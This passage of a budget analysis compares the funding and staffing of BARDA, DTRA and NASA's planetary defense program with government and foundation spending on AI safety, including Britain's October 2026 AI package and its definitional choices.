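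The same change affects the staffing tables, in which BARDA goes from 268 FTE in 2026 to none in 2027. No jobs would be lost, because the new line would have 734 FTE, the same number as the offices and programs whose staff it would absorb. A comparison that took BARDA's 2027 figures directly from these tables would therefore show a large research budget but no staff.

### What officials think BARDA needs

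BARDA receives much less than the government estimates it needs. In July 2026, ASPR (2026) published a multiyear budget for the federal agencies that work on medical countermeasures. ASPR estimated that BARDA would need $13.7 billion in fiscal 2027, about six times its 2026 appropriation, and another $19.5 billion over the following two years.

These figures are what the document calls "agency professional judgment", not a budget request. The president asked for about an eighth as much for 2027. The officials who made the estimate would have more to spend if Congress accepted it.

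BARDA's own officials estimate that it has about a sixth of the money it needs. Its budget therefore doesn't show what adequate funding looks like, although advocates for AI funding sometimes treat the older programs as examples of it. An AI institute could match BARDA's budget and still be short of money, or be well funded at a small fraction of it, depending on what its own work costs.

### Regular and emergency funding

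BARDA's regular budget has grown slowly, with the three lines together rising by 5 percent between fiscal 2023 and 2026. Project BioShield had $780 million in fiscal 2022, according to the Alliance for Biosecurity (2025), an industry coalition, and $850 million in fiscal 2026. If prices had risen by 3 percent a year, the fund would have needed $878 million in 2026 to keep its purchasing power. The coalition, whose members stand to gain from a bigger fund, asked Congress for $1 billion.

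The influenza line fell by $20 million in fiscal 2025, but the program may not have shrunk that year. An ASPR operating plan (2026) shows that the program also received $20 million left over from earlier influenza appropriations, as Congress had instructed. In 2026, the line stayed at the lower level and the program received no such addition.

BARDA also receives emergency funding on top of its regular budget. Money for countermeasures against newly emerging diseases has come mainly from emergency bills, such as those for Ebola, Zika and COVID-19, according to GHTC, a coalition that lobbies for global health research. GHTC argues that this makes BARDA react to outbreaks when it should be preparing for them. In the regular budget, Congress sets aside only $10 million a year for "Disease X", a stand-in for unknown viruses that could cause a pandemic.

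BARDA's regular budget is the right one to compare with the budgets of AI institutes, which pay for monitoring and preparation. BARDA's pandemic funding in 2020 and 2021 paid for the response to a disaster already under way, so a fair comparison for it would be whatever governments spent after a catastrophe involving AI.

Emergency funds also make BARDA's results look cheaper than they were. In fiscal 2025 BARDA helped ten new products get a license or similar clearance, against a target of four. ASPR notes that both emergency and regular funds paid for these results. Dividing the year's appropriation by ten would therefore understate the cost per product, and it would also omit the many years of earlier spending on each one.

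### The cancelled mRNA projects

On August 5, 2025, the health department, HHS, announced that BARDA would wind down its work on mRNA vaccines, the type Pfizer and Moderna made against COVID-19. The decision affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that mRNA vaccines did not protect well against upper respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu. Many vaccine researchers disagreed, because the COVID-19 vaccines had worked well against severe illness and mRNA vaccines can be quickly redesigned for a new virus.

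The $500 million equals nearly half of BARDA's annual research line, but it was not a cut to the agency's annual budget. BARDA ended its contracts with Emory University and Tiba Biotech and removed the mRNA work from three other contracts. It also turned down proposals from companies including Pfizer and Sanofi Pasteur, and reworked several joint projects with the Pentagon. So the total appears to combine money already committed with money BARDA had only considered spending. Two projects near completion, by Arcturus and Amplitude, could continue.

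Kennedy promised to move the funding to other kinds of vaccine, so the cancellation changed what BARDA bought more than how much money it had. Six months later Congress raised the research line by $35 million. The explanatory statement published by the Senate Appropriations Committee supported work on "platform technologies", methods that developers can adapt to many different threats. mRNA is one of these, and the statement's instructions for BARDA set no conditions on it, leaving the choice to ASPR.

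BARDA's budget rose in the same year that it gave up a whole class of vaccines. Whether the country became better or worse prepared depends on how well the replacements work, which appropriations don't measure.

### The stockpile

BARDA and the Strategic National Stockpile pay for different things, though some accounts of American biodefense combine their budgets, which would bring the fiscal 2026 total to $3,208 million. BARDA develops a product and usually makes the first purchase. The stockpile then stores it, tests whether old lots are still good, replaces what expires and sends supplies to the states. The stockpile has 181 FTE of its own and an inventory worth $11.9 billion.

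BARDA's successes make the stockpile more expensive to run. A vaccine bought through BioShield eventually expires, and replacing it usually comes out of the stockpile's budget. Up to 13 more products are due to move into the stockpile by fiscal 2029, and ASPR (2026) warned that the stockpile's budget had not kept pace with the cost of maintaining its required supplies. Officials estimate that the stockpile needs $2,052 million for fiscal 2027, about twice what it receives.

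Storage alone is expensive. In fiscal 2025 the stockpile closed three warehouses, two for protective equipment and one for vaccines or other products that need extreme cold. The closures freed almost $38 million in the first year, nearly four times the annual appropriation of the American AI center.

### Why BARDA spends $8 million per employee

BARDA's three budget lines come to $8.2 million for each of its 268 FTE. Programs receive 95 percent of the budget, or $2,102 million. The other $105.7 million pays for salaries and related expenses, at about $394,000 per FTE, which is not far above the $350,000 that the Institute for Progress assumed for an employee of the American AI center.

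That 95 percent is an upper limit on the share that reaches outside organizations. Within advanced research and development, the limit is 90 percent. Some of the money goes to universities and other government bodies, so the share for private companies must be lower.

ASPR breaks down its spending by type only for the whole organization. In fiscal 2026 about $212 million, or 6 percent, was for pay and benefits, $405 million for research and development contracts, and $700 million for advisory and assistance services. The largest item, $1,992 million, was for goods and services from other federal agencies, which may well have passed much of it on to companies, so the breakdown is hard to interpret. If those agencies also reported the money as their own, someone adding up federal budgets could count it twice.

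Work on Ebola and related viruses shows how a product moves through the system, starting with research contracts. After paying to develop vaccines and treatments for Ebola, BARDA used the same technologies to bring candidates against the Sudan and Marburg viruses into clinical trials. Doctors could then use some of these experimental products during outbreaks.

The fiscal 2027 request would use the BioShield fund to pay for late-stage development of the Sudan and Marburg products and to buy more of the Ebola ones. Purchased products go to the stockpile or stay with the manufacturer under contract. In 2025 the stockpile sent Ervebo, an Ebola vaccine, to treatment centers in five states, including Colorado and Montana, to protect laboratory and health workers who might handle a case.

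Suppose BARDA agrees to pay a company $200 million over five years for a Marburg vaccine and assigns five employees to set the terms, visit the factory, review the trial results and decide each year whether to continue. The company employs 95 scientists, engineers and trial staff. BARDA then spends $40 million a year with five employees, or $8 million per employee, which is close to its real average.

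If BARDA hired the company's 95 people and did the work itself, the same $40 million would cover 100 employees, at $400,000 each. The vaccine and its cost would be the same, but BARDA would have many more employees and a much smaller budget per employee. An AI institute that runs its own tests is like BARDA doing the work itself, so its low spending per employee is weak evidence of whether its employees have what they need.

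BARDA also uses methods that need even fewer staff. Outside partners run a network of five hubs that supported more than 60 young companies in 2025. BARDA's newest such effort is a $100 million prize competition for antiviral drugs. Entrants in a prize competition take on much of the risk of failure, and the sponsor doesn't have to supervise each laboratory.

BARDA's 268 FTE comprise 260 civilians and 8 people whom ASPR classes as military, probably officers of the uniformed Public Health Service. The figure excludes contractors, even those who work alongside BARDA's staff. ASPR's $700 million for advisory and assistance services suggests that it buys a lot of outside expertise, so well over 268 people could be doing BARDA's administrative and scientific work.

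### DTRA's four accounts

DTRA's budget is harder to compare than BARDA's because Congress funds DTRA through several defense accounts. Money for day-to-day operations comes from a $56 billion operation and maintenance account that DTRA shares with other defense agencies. Research and procurement money comes from two more shared accounts, and Cooperative Threat Reduction has its own account.

That account pays for work with other countries to destroy, secure and detect nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and materials, and to stop smugglers from moving them. It received $282.8 million for fiscal 2026, down from $296.1 million in 2025, according to the Department of War's *Operation and Maintenance Programs (O-1)* (2026). The administration requested $221.3 million for fiscal 2027, 22 percent less than in 2026. The cut fits the administration's wider policy on foreign aid. DTRA is reshaping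 the program to follow a review of foreign assistance and to have allies carry more of the cost, according to the agency's *FY 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2025).

DTRA's total budget is more than $282.8 million, because that figure excludes operations, research and procurement. Some procurement items are quite small, such as the $1.8 million for portable cyber toolkits and replacement equipment in the fiscal 2026 request, according to HigherGov's *DTRA Cyber Activities*.

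DTRA's operations money pays for inspectors who check that other countries are complying with arms control treaties, and for escorts who accompany foreign inspectors at American sites. It also covers running 32 stations that monitor for nuclear tests, training foreign forces to deal with radioactive or chemical material, and rehearsing the response to an accident with an American nuclear weapon. DTRA teams also attack the military's own networks and facilities to find weak points, which is the agency's closest equivalent to the red-teaming that AI institutes do.

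The research budget is more military. DTRA tests how well equipment would survive a nuclear explosion and builds software that predicts the damage from American and enemy weapons. It also helps commanders choose weapons for particular targets. In 2025 General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the agency "the world's leading expert on deeply buried underground targets".

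A large part of DTRA's budget therefore supports American nuclear forces and war planning. Deterrence is a different activity from reducing the risk that a dangerous technology gets out of control, though it arguably prevents catastrophe too. Using DTRA's full budget would thus overstate how much the government spends on the kind of protection AI institutes offer. Cooperative Threat Reduction and the treaty work are closer matches.

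DTRA's accounts also leave out some costs of the remedies it oversees. DTRA staff escorted the international inspectors who confirmed that the United States had destroyed all the chemical weapons it originally declared, but a separate account paid for the destruction. The research and development part of that account alone had $754.8 million in fiscal 2025, falling to $210.0 million in 2026 and a requested $56.0 million in 2027, according to the Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026). The funding is falling because the job is nearly finished. AI testing has no comparable end point as long as developers keep releasing new models.

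### Biological work and double counting

DTRA's spending on biological threats cannot be given as a simple percentage of its budget because the agency organizes most of its work by task, such as inspection, detection or training. A single course on border security, for example, may cover all kinds of weapons. The Cooperative Threat Reduction program covers biological, nuclear and chemical threats. Even if its entire $282.8 million went to biology, that would be about an eighth of BARDA's budget.

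DTRA also does biological work with money that Congress gives to the Pentagon's Chemical and Biological Defense Program. That program has its own budget, and it develops and buys protective suits, sensors, vaccines and treatments for the armed forces. For fiscal 2027, its purchases are listed under the Office of the Secretary of Defense in the Department of War's *Defense-Wide Justification Book Volume 1 of 2* (2026). In the previous year's request, DTRA's own research had a separate volume, the Department of Defense's *Defense-Wide Justification Book Volume 5 of 5* (2025).

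DTRA and the Chemical and Biological Defense Program overlap in practice. When the Pentagon created DTRA in 1998, it put the program's science and technology work into the new agency. A DTRA scientist can therefore manage a vaccine project that the program pays for.

If Congress gave DTRA $1 billion and the Chemical and Biological Defense Program another $1 billion, and DTRA managed $400 million of the program's research, DTRA could fairly say that it managed $1.4 billion. Adding the program's full $1 billion to that would count the $400 million twice and give a total of $2.4 billion, although Congress provided only $2 billion. Adding up appropriations, regardless of who manages the money, avoids this double counting.

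BARDA's joint projects with the Pentagon could also be counted twice, because each partner could list them among its own. Several of the mRNA vaccine projects that BARDA dropped or reworked in 2025 were collaborations with a military office.

### DTRA's staff and contractors

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *DTRA RD By the Numbers* (2026) lists 392 military personnel and federal civilians in the agency's research and development directorate in January 2026. That is nearly one and a half times BARDA's entire staff. Before a reorganization in October 2025, DTRA had eight other directorates, including on-site inspection, nuclear weapons, Cooperative Threat Reduction and human resources, so the agency's full headcount must be considerably higher.

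Contractors add to that number. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Operation and Maintenance, Defense-Wide Fiscal Year (FY) 2020 President's Budget* describes a continual effort to balance civilian employees, travel and service support contracts. An agency that makes this trade-off can replace employees with contractors, which reduces its official headcount but not the number of people at work.

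DTRA probably passes a smaller share of its money to outside firms than the 95 percent that BARDA does. Government employees do the work of inspecting foreign missile sites and advising military commanders, and BARDA mostly doesn't have that cost. Research contracts and purchases must still account for a good part of DTRA's budget.

DTRA's independent auditor accepted its financial statements for fiscal 2025, for the second year in a row, but found serious weaknesses in how the agency tracks its unpaid bills and its obligations, the sums it has committed to spend. DTRA's overall accounts are therefore fairly trustworthy, but figures for what it had committed at a given time deserve more caution than the amounts Congress appropriated.

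## What NASA spends on planetary defense

NASA has about $340 million for planetary defense in fiscal 2026. Of that, $300 million is for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope for finding near-Earth objects (NEOs), which are asteroids and comets that come close to Earth's orbit. The other $40 million or so covers the rest of the program, including searches with telescopes on the ground. NASA plans to launch NEO Surveyor by June 2028 and expects total planetary defense spending to fall to about $80 million a year afterwards. A comparison with the AI institutes' budgets can therefore change fourfold depending on the year used.

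### From $4 million to $340 million

In the early 2000s, NASA spent about $4 million a year on planetary defense, according to *Day of Action Deep Prep*, a briefing for people who lobby Congress from The Planetary Society, a space advocacy group. NASA was then looking for objects more than a kilometer across, as a House committee had asked it to do in 1994. It reached that goal in 12 years, according to Popular Science's *It’s not sci-fi*. At $4 million a year, the whole search would have cost about $50 million.

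In 2005 Congress set a target for finding asteroids at least 140 meters across, which was much harder to meet because smaller asteroids are fainter and far more numerous. Congress set aside no money for it, and the search languished for five years, as Dreier (2019) recounted in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*. The budget then grew tenfold in the five years to 2014, according to *NASA Asteroid Search Program Needs More Structure, Audit Finds*. By then the program was also looking for targets for NASA's separate Asteroid Redirect Mission. The growth of more than 4,000 percent in Dreier's title covers the ten years to 2019, when NASA was building DART, its asteroid-deflection test. DART probably accounted for most of the increase after 2014.

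| Fiscal year | Total, $ million | NEO Surveyor | Everything else | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2000s | About 4 | None | About 4 | Typical year |
| 2014 | About 40 | None | About 40 | Estimate from growth rate |
| 2019 | About 160 | Not found | Not found | Estimate from growth rate |
| 2023 | 135.5 | 90.0 | 45.5 | Operating plan |
| 2024 | 296.7 | 255.7 | 41.0 | Operating plan |
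| 2025 | Not found | Not found | About 41 | Budget for asteroid searches and related research |
| 2026 | About 340 | 300.0 | About 40 | Appropriation for the telescope; estimate for the rest |
| 2027 | 346.3 | 305.5 | 40.8 | NASA projection from May 2025 |
| 2028 | 81.0 | 37.1 | 44.0 | Same projection |
| 2029 | 84.1 | 33.1 | 51.0 | Same projection |
| 2030 | 74.0 | 33.0 | 41.0 | Same projection |

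The 2023 and 2025 figures come from *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), an audit by NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG). The 2024 figures and the projections come from NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025). That summary gives no 2025 total for planetary defense because that year's stopgap funding law did not divide NASA's money among its smaller programs.

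Congress gave NEO Surveyor $300.0 million for 2026, almost $34 million more than the administration had requested (Kiraly 2026, *You just saved NASA's budget*). The administration requested $38.0 million for the rest of planetary defense, on which NASA had been spending about $41 million a year, so the 2026 total is probably between $338 million and $341 million. The exact amount should be in the 2026 spending plan, which the White House has since released (Klotz, *White House Releases NASA Fiscal 2026 Spending Plan*).

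The administration's request for fiscal 2027 would cut NASA's planetary science division, which includes planetary defense, by 26 percent to $1,875 million, according to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President’s Budget Request* (2026). NEO Surveyor would keep its funding. But the request omits the amounts for earlier years, as The Planetary Society's *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* notes, so cuts to smaller programs are hard to measure.

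The House bill for 2027 would provide at least $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor, about 5 percent less than in 2026, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. The telescope would receive at least $583.7 million over the two years, $12 million more than NASA had planned. Congress would have provided some of the money earlier than NASA expected.

### One telescope under construction

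NEO Surveyor detects the infrared glow of asteroids warmed by sunlight, so it can find dark ones that reflect too little light for telescopes on the ground to detect. It can also measure asteroids' sizes more accurately, because a small bright asteroid and a large dark one can look the same in visible light. From space, it can watch for objects that approach from the direction of the Sun, where glare hides them from observers on Earth.

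Construction took up 66 percent of the planetary defense budget in 2023, 86 percent in 2024 and almost 90 percent in 2026. These budgets no longer included DART, which launched in November 2021 and ended with its impact ten months later.

NASA estimated in May 2021 that NEO Surveyor would cost $896 million to $991 million over its life. By November 2022 the estimate had risen to $1,595 million, and the launch had slipped from 2026 to 2028. The inspector general blames much of this on unsteady funding. NASA projected that the project would need $174.2 million in 2023. But with costs rising on other planetary missions, the agency asked Congress for only $40 million, Popular Science reported. Congress gave the project $90 million.

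Engineers kept working on the telescope's instrument, the riskiest part, and postponed work on the rest of the spacecraft. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) then had to renegotiate its contracts with two suppliers, which added $136 million to the cost of those contracts. The increase was larger than the project's $84 million funding shortfall in 2023, although shortfalls in other years also contributed to it. The project has since kept to its revised cost and schedule, and David, a columnist for Space.com, reported that the telescope could launch as early as September 2027.

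Spreading the cost of the telescope over its life would give a better annual figure for planetary defense. If the $1.6 billion covers about 12 years, from preliminary design in 2021 through the first five years of searching, it averages about $133 million a year. Adding $41 million for everything else gives about $174 million, roughly half of the 2026 total.

### What remains without the telescope

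The $41 million program has two main survey teams, Catalina in Arizona and Pan-STARRS in Hawaii. It also has a warning system called ATLAS, whose four telescopes scan the whole dark sky every 24 hours. The Minor Planet Center, at the Smithsonian's observatory in Massachusetts, collects observers' sightings and calculates a first orbit. JPL then refines the orbit and checks for possible collisions with Earth. If an object more than 10 meters across has at least a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth, NASA must alert the White House, Congress and other agencies.

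NASA used this procedure in January 2025, after ATLAS discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4. The same program paid for the warning and for further observations the next month, which all but ruled out an impact.

The program also pays for research on deflection. Besides hitting an asteroid with a spacecraft, scientists have proposed pushing it with a beam of ions, pulling it with the gravity of a nearby spacecraft, or setting off a nuclear explosion. NASA has tested only the spacecraft impact, with DART, and has no other deflection mission under way. Scientists have urged it to practice sending a spacecraft quickly past a threatening asteroid. NASA promised the inspector general a long-range plan by March 2027, but its 2025 projections include no new mission after NEO Surveyor.

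The ground-based equipment is more than 21 years old on average. Pan-STARRS needs to replace two cameras, and manufacturers no longer make some of the observatories' spare parts. NEO Surveyor will add to the observatories' work, because other telescopes have to follow up its discoveries to determine their orbits. The inspector general expects the number of detections to rise tenfold once NEO Surveyor and a new observatory in Chile are both running. NASA projects that planetary defense funding outside NEO Surveyor will rise by only about a quarter, to $51 million in 2029, and then fall to $41 million.

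### The office and the people it pays

In May 2025 the Planetary Defense Coordination Office had one full-time civil servant and one contractor. Part-time help from other NASA staff added up to about three full-time jobs. Since NASA founded the office in 2016, it has averaged about 4.5 full-time equivalents, spread over seven or eight people. The staff help oversee 42 tasks in NASA's planetary defense plan, many of which involve other parts of the agency.

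Two internal reviews in 2023 concluded that NASA's planetary defense office had too few people. NASA never released the first because the office that wrote it expected objections from agency leaders, and in March 2025 NASA announced that it would close that office. In the second, the planetary defense office asked for a deputy and an executive officer. NASA had not acted on that request by January 2025, but later promised to define a better structure for the office by March 2026.

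NASA's 2024 planetary defense budget came to $66 million for each of the office's 4.5 full-time-equivalent staff, eight times BARDA's $8.2 million per person. Most of the difference comes from NEO Surveyor, which another NASA office manages. Excluding NEO Surveyor, the budget was about $9 million per person, close to BARDA's figure. Like BARDA, the planetary defense office mostly chooses and supervises work that other organizations carry out.

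The University of Arizona runs the Catalina survey, and the University of Hawaii runs Pan-STARRS and ATLAS. A team at NASA's Ames Research Center models the damage an impact would do. The California Institute of Technology operates JPL for NASA, so JPL's engineers aren't among NASA's roughly 18,000 civil servants. BAE Systems is building the NEO Surveyor spacecraft, Utah State University's Space Dynamics Laboratory is assembling and testing its instrument, and SpaceX has a contract worth about $100 million to launch it.

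These people probably number in the hundreds. If half of the $41 million pays for staff at $200,000 each, that covers about 100 people. If half of NEO Surveyor's $300 million pays for staff at $350,000 each, that covers about 430 more. The real numbers could be quite different, but they must be far larger than the office's own staff. The office has fewer staff than the American AI center, but that comparison leaves out most of the people working on asteroids for NASA.

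### What the budget line leaves out

The largest omission is probably the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which will survey the southern sky for ten years. The National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy fund it. Rubin should find many near-Earth objects, but it is a general observatory, so only part of its cost can fairly be counted as planetary defense spending.

NASA also funds asteroid radar outside its planetary defense budget. Its main asteroid radar, at Goldstone in California, belongs to the network of antennas that communicates with distant spacecraft, and that network's budget pays for it. When an asteroid passes close enough, a few minutes of radar can greatly improve the estimate of its orbit and reveal its shape and spin. Communicating with spacecraft takes priority, so Goldstone can study only 40 to 60 near-Earth objects a year. NASA planned to take Goldstone's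 largest antenna out of service for maintenance from 2026 to 2028. The National Science Foundation's Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico, which also did this work, collapsed in 2020.

NASA's OSIRIS-APEX mission is also outside the planetary defense budget line. It will send a spacecraft that has already visited one asteroid to Apophis, an asteroid that will pass within 20,000 miles of Earth in April 2029. The administration proposed canceling the mission, but Congress gave it $20 million for 2026. OSIRIS-APEX would arrive two months after the flyby. The European Space Agency has begun planning a mission that would arrive before the flyby, so scientists could compare Apophis before and after. European governments would pay for that spacecraft, and American researchers would benefit from its results.

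Other federal agencies cover smaller costs. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and NASA jointly rehearse the response to an impact about every two years, and the US Space Force shares data on fireballs in the atmosphere. The national strategy gives roles to 17 federal bodies, most of which would probably have much of the necessary staff and equipment even without planetary defense.

### Progress toward the 90 percent target

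Congress wanted NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 meters across by 2020. NASA had found about 45 percent by April 2025, up from 24 percent in September 2014, an increase of about two percentage points a year. At that pace, the figure would now be about 48 percent and would reach 90 percent in the late 2040s.

The percentages are less exact than they look, because nobody knows how many such asteroids there are. NASA estimates the total from a count in part of the sky. Dreier put the share at 40 percent in January 2019, which would mean progress has been much slower since then, but the estimated total may also have changed.

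Between 2014 and 2024, NASA's annual planetary defense budget rose from about $40 million to almost $300 million, while the number of large near-Earth objects found each year fell from nearly 500 to about 400. The extra money went first to DART, which was not designed to find asteroids, and then to a telescope that has not yet launched. Ground-based telescopes have made 97 percent of the discoveries in this size range. In 2024, $41 million paid for about 400 of these discoveries, or roughly $100,000 each, but it also paid for tracking the objects and finding smaller ones.

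NEO Surveyor should speed up the search. It must find at least two-thirds of the potentially hazardous asteroids larger than 140 meters within five years, and NASA hopes to reach 90 percent within 10 to 12 years of operation. If it launches on schedule, NASA would meet the 90 percent target between about 2037 and 2040, up to 20 years late.

### The bill that NASA shares with the American AI center

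Congress funds NASA and the American AI center through the same annual commerce, justice and science bill. The fiscal 2026 bill provided $78.0 billion, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*. NASA received $24.4 billion, or 31 percent, and the AI center was allotted up to $10 million, or about 0.013 percent.

The appropriations committees divide each year's money among 12 bills, and the legislators who write each bill normally have to stay within its share. To give the AI center the extra $17 million that the administration requested for 2027, they would have to take it from something else in the same bill, such as NASA, the FBI or the weather service.

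The House's 2027 ceiling for the bill that funds NASA is $77.3 billion, $670 million less than in 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*. The nondefense part would fall by about $1.3 billion. The bill would keep NASA's total budget flat but cut its science budget by 17 percent to pay for increases elsewhere in the agency, according to *House Appropriators advance key NASA funding bill* (Kiraly, 2026).

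Even so, planetary defense and AI safety compete for money only indirectly. The extra $17 million is less than 0.1 percent of NASA's budget, and it would more likely come from NIST's other laboratories. Planetary defense competes mainly with other NASA missions, and high-profile projects such as the Perseverance Mars rover drew on the same money. The inspector general found that planetary defense has long been at a disadvantage because NASA's science directorate values exploration more than practical work that protects the public.

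The wording of the bills also protects the telescope's funding more than the AI center's. The House report for 2027 sets a minimum for NEO Surveyor, so NASA would need the appropriations committees' agreement to spend less. The AI center's 2026 funding has only a maximum, so NIST could give the center less than $10 million and still comply.

Congress can provide money outside the ceiling through a separate law. In 2025 it gave NASA $10 billion over six years this way, mainly for human spaceflight. About $3.1 billion of that was for fiscal 2026, and Kiraly says this money helped Congress protect NASA's science budget. The AI center could receive money the same way.

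BARDA and DTRA get their money from the health and defense bills, which have separate limits. Cutting BARDA's budget would not normally free money for the AI center, while cutting NASA's could.

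## What counts as spending on AI safety

Planetary defense has its own line in NASA's budget. AI safety has no equivalent, because governments, companies and foundations all pay for it and define it differently. Britain's October 2026 AI package includes £160 million for safety if only work on dangerous AI systems counts, or £479 million if defenses against biological and cyber threats also count. A headline about the package called all of it AI security funding.

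### The choices behind a total

Anyone adding up AI safety spending must choose whether to classify programs by their purpose or their effect. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million in general support. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 history of the field posted on the forum LessWrong, counts the grant as most of the $43.2 million that the foundation spent on technical safety that year. That is reasonable if spending is classified by the donor's purpose. The effect is harder to judge, because the general support also helped OpenAI become a leading developer of the systems that AI safety institutes now test.

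Purpose is a more practical test than effects, since funders state their purpose and nobody can measure the effects in advance. But a government can easily label a program "safety" or "security" when it wanted the program for other reasons.

The total also depends on which harms are counted. Counting only catastrophic risks would exclude some of the Canadian institute's research, such as its work on how models treat speakers of different dialects. Counting all harms would include that research, and could also add spending on privacy, consumer protection and help for people who lose their jobs to AI.

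Company and foundation money belongs in an estimate of the world's total effort on AI safety, but not in a comparison with BARDA, DTRA and NASA, whose budgets are public money. If the comparison included AI developers' own spending, it would also have to include drug companies' spending on vaccines and antibiotics.

### The British package of October 2026

HM Treasury announced most of the package on October 24, four days before the Budget. Dunya News' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) carried a Reuters story that described the money as "largely geared towards" defense against health and security threats, but the headline omitted "largely". EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) was more precise, attributing £415 million of the £621 million total to four security programs.

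Koopman reported that on Budget day the chancellor added £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. Another £24 million is for improving cybersecurity in public services such as hospitals and schools. These additions bring the itemized total to £685 million.

| Item, £ million | Amount | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
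|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| National Agentic Security Unit | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| AI biosecurity | 165 | 0 | 165 | 165 |
| Cyber defense | 130 | 0 | 130 | 130 |
| Cybersecurity of public services | 24 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Research on AI's economic effects | 23 | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| Support for AI companies | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chip design, regional projects and a prize | 63 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
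| Total | 685 | 160 | 479 | 502 |

The narrow definition covers work on AI systems themselves, which means testing them, learning to control them and responding when they escape control. It includes 23 percent of the package. Even £160 million probably overstates spending on catastrophic risks, because AISI also works on fraud and child sexual abuse.

The middle definition adds defenses against attacks that AI could make easier, which brings the total to 70 percent of the package. Much of the added money pays for AI tools. The National Cyber Shield will use AI agents to defend computer networks, and a new center will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The AI Biosecurity Lab will use advanced models to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. These programs could limit the damage from an AI-assisted attack, but they would also help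 against ordinary hackers and natural epidemics.

The link to AI is weakest for £65 million of the biosecurity money. According to HM Treasury, it will pay for better monitoring of biological threats and for medical countermeasures against priority pathogens, which a government might fund even if advanced AI did not exist. Without this £65 million, the middle total would be £414 million.

The wide definition also counts spending on economic harm. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Economics Institute will receive £23 million over three years. The Treasury's separate £10 million a year for research on jobs would add £30 million over the same period. That may be why Koopman put the package at more than £700 million.

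None of the three definitions includes the £120 million for AI companies. Half of that money goes to an investment fund that will expand into areas such as robotics. The Treasury argues that British technology makes the country less dependent on foreign suppliers. That is a kind of security, but it has little to do with making AI systems safe, and more capable robots could add to the risks.

A definition based on how severe the harm could be might include the package's spending on biosecurity but exclude its spending on the computers of schools and local authorities. The total would then be £325 million, or £455 million with the £130 million for cyber defense, some of which protects critical infrastructure.

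The narrow definition works best for a comparison with the older American programs. BARDA already pays for vaccines and treatments against biological attack, so counting Britain's biosecurity money as AI safety spending would put the same kind of work on both sides of the comparison. Even the £160 million can't go straight into a table of annual budgets, because the government hasn't said how many years it covers.

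### Computing time and model credits

The biosecurity laboratory's funding looks up to three times as large when it includes company contributions. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announces backing of up to £300 million, of which the government will provide £100 million. OpenAI promises another £100 million in computing and model credits, which are prepaid use of its models, and Anthropic promises up to £100 million in credits. Both companies will also give the laboratory access to their models, and Anthropic will provide technical support.

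At face value, the companies' contributions would raise the middle total for the British package from £479 million to £679 million. But credits can't pay salaries or buy laboratory equipment. If the laboratory receives £100 million in credits and would otherwise have spent £20 million of its own money on AI models, the credits free that £20 million for other uses. The remaining £80 million would allow extra work that the laboratory wouldn't have bought at full price, so it would be worth less to the laboratory than £80 million in cash.

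The cost to the company is different again. If it spends £40 million running the models for the laboratory, a gift with a face value of £100 million costs it £40 million plus any sales it loses. The gift costs less if the laboratory leaves some of the credits unused.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also receives in-kind support through priority access to public computing programs worth over £1.5 billion. The annual value of that access depends on how long the machines last and how much of their time AISI uses. AISI doesn't publish its share, so the following figures are only an illustration. If the machines last five years, the programs cost £300 million a year. A tenth of their time would then be worth £30 million a year, half of AISI's planned budget for 2026–27.

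Public computing also creates a risk of double counting, because the government has already paid for the machines from another budget. A comparison of AISI's resources with the American center's should include AISI's share of the computing, but a total of all British spending on AI should count the machines only once. Company credits don't raise this problem, because they were never public money.

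Access to unreleased models can be more valuable to a tester than credits, but it has no market price. A budget comparison should list it separately, without estimating its monetary value.

### Foundations

Foundations now spend much more on AI safety than AISI does. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists 11 funders with their giving in 2025 and expected giving in 2026. The table shows the five that expect to give the most. The other six would add only a few percent.

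| Funder, $ million | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | Bulletin's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | First half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate from grants so far and overall plans |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Plan in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | Middle of an announced range |
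| Total | 525 | 1,730 | |

The 2025 total is more reliable than the 2026 one, but neither is exact. For Coefficient, the bulletin adds up the published grants from two Coefficient funds. One fund covers global catastrophic risks in general, so the $400 million may include grants for work on other dangers. The figure also omits any grants Coefficient doesn't publish.

The bulletin may count some money twice, because several of these organizations give to one another or advise the same donors. Longview mostly advises wealthy philanthropists on which grants to make, and the bulletin counts the money Longview directs as Longview's own. The possible errors are large, but even half of the $525 million would be more than three times AISI's planned annual budget of about $80 million.

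The OpenAI Foundation is hard to classify. The nonprofit owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its wealth depends on the success of a company whose models the institutes test. Its work on what it calls AI resilience includes model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Only the model safety work would clearly meet the narrow definition used for the British package.

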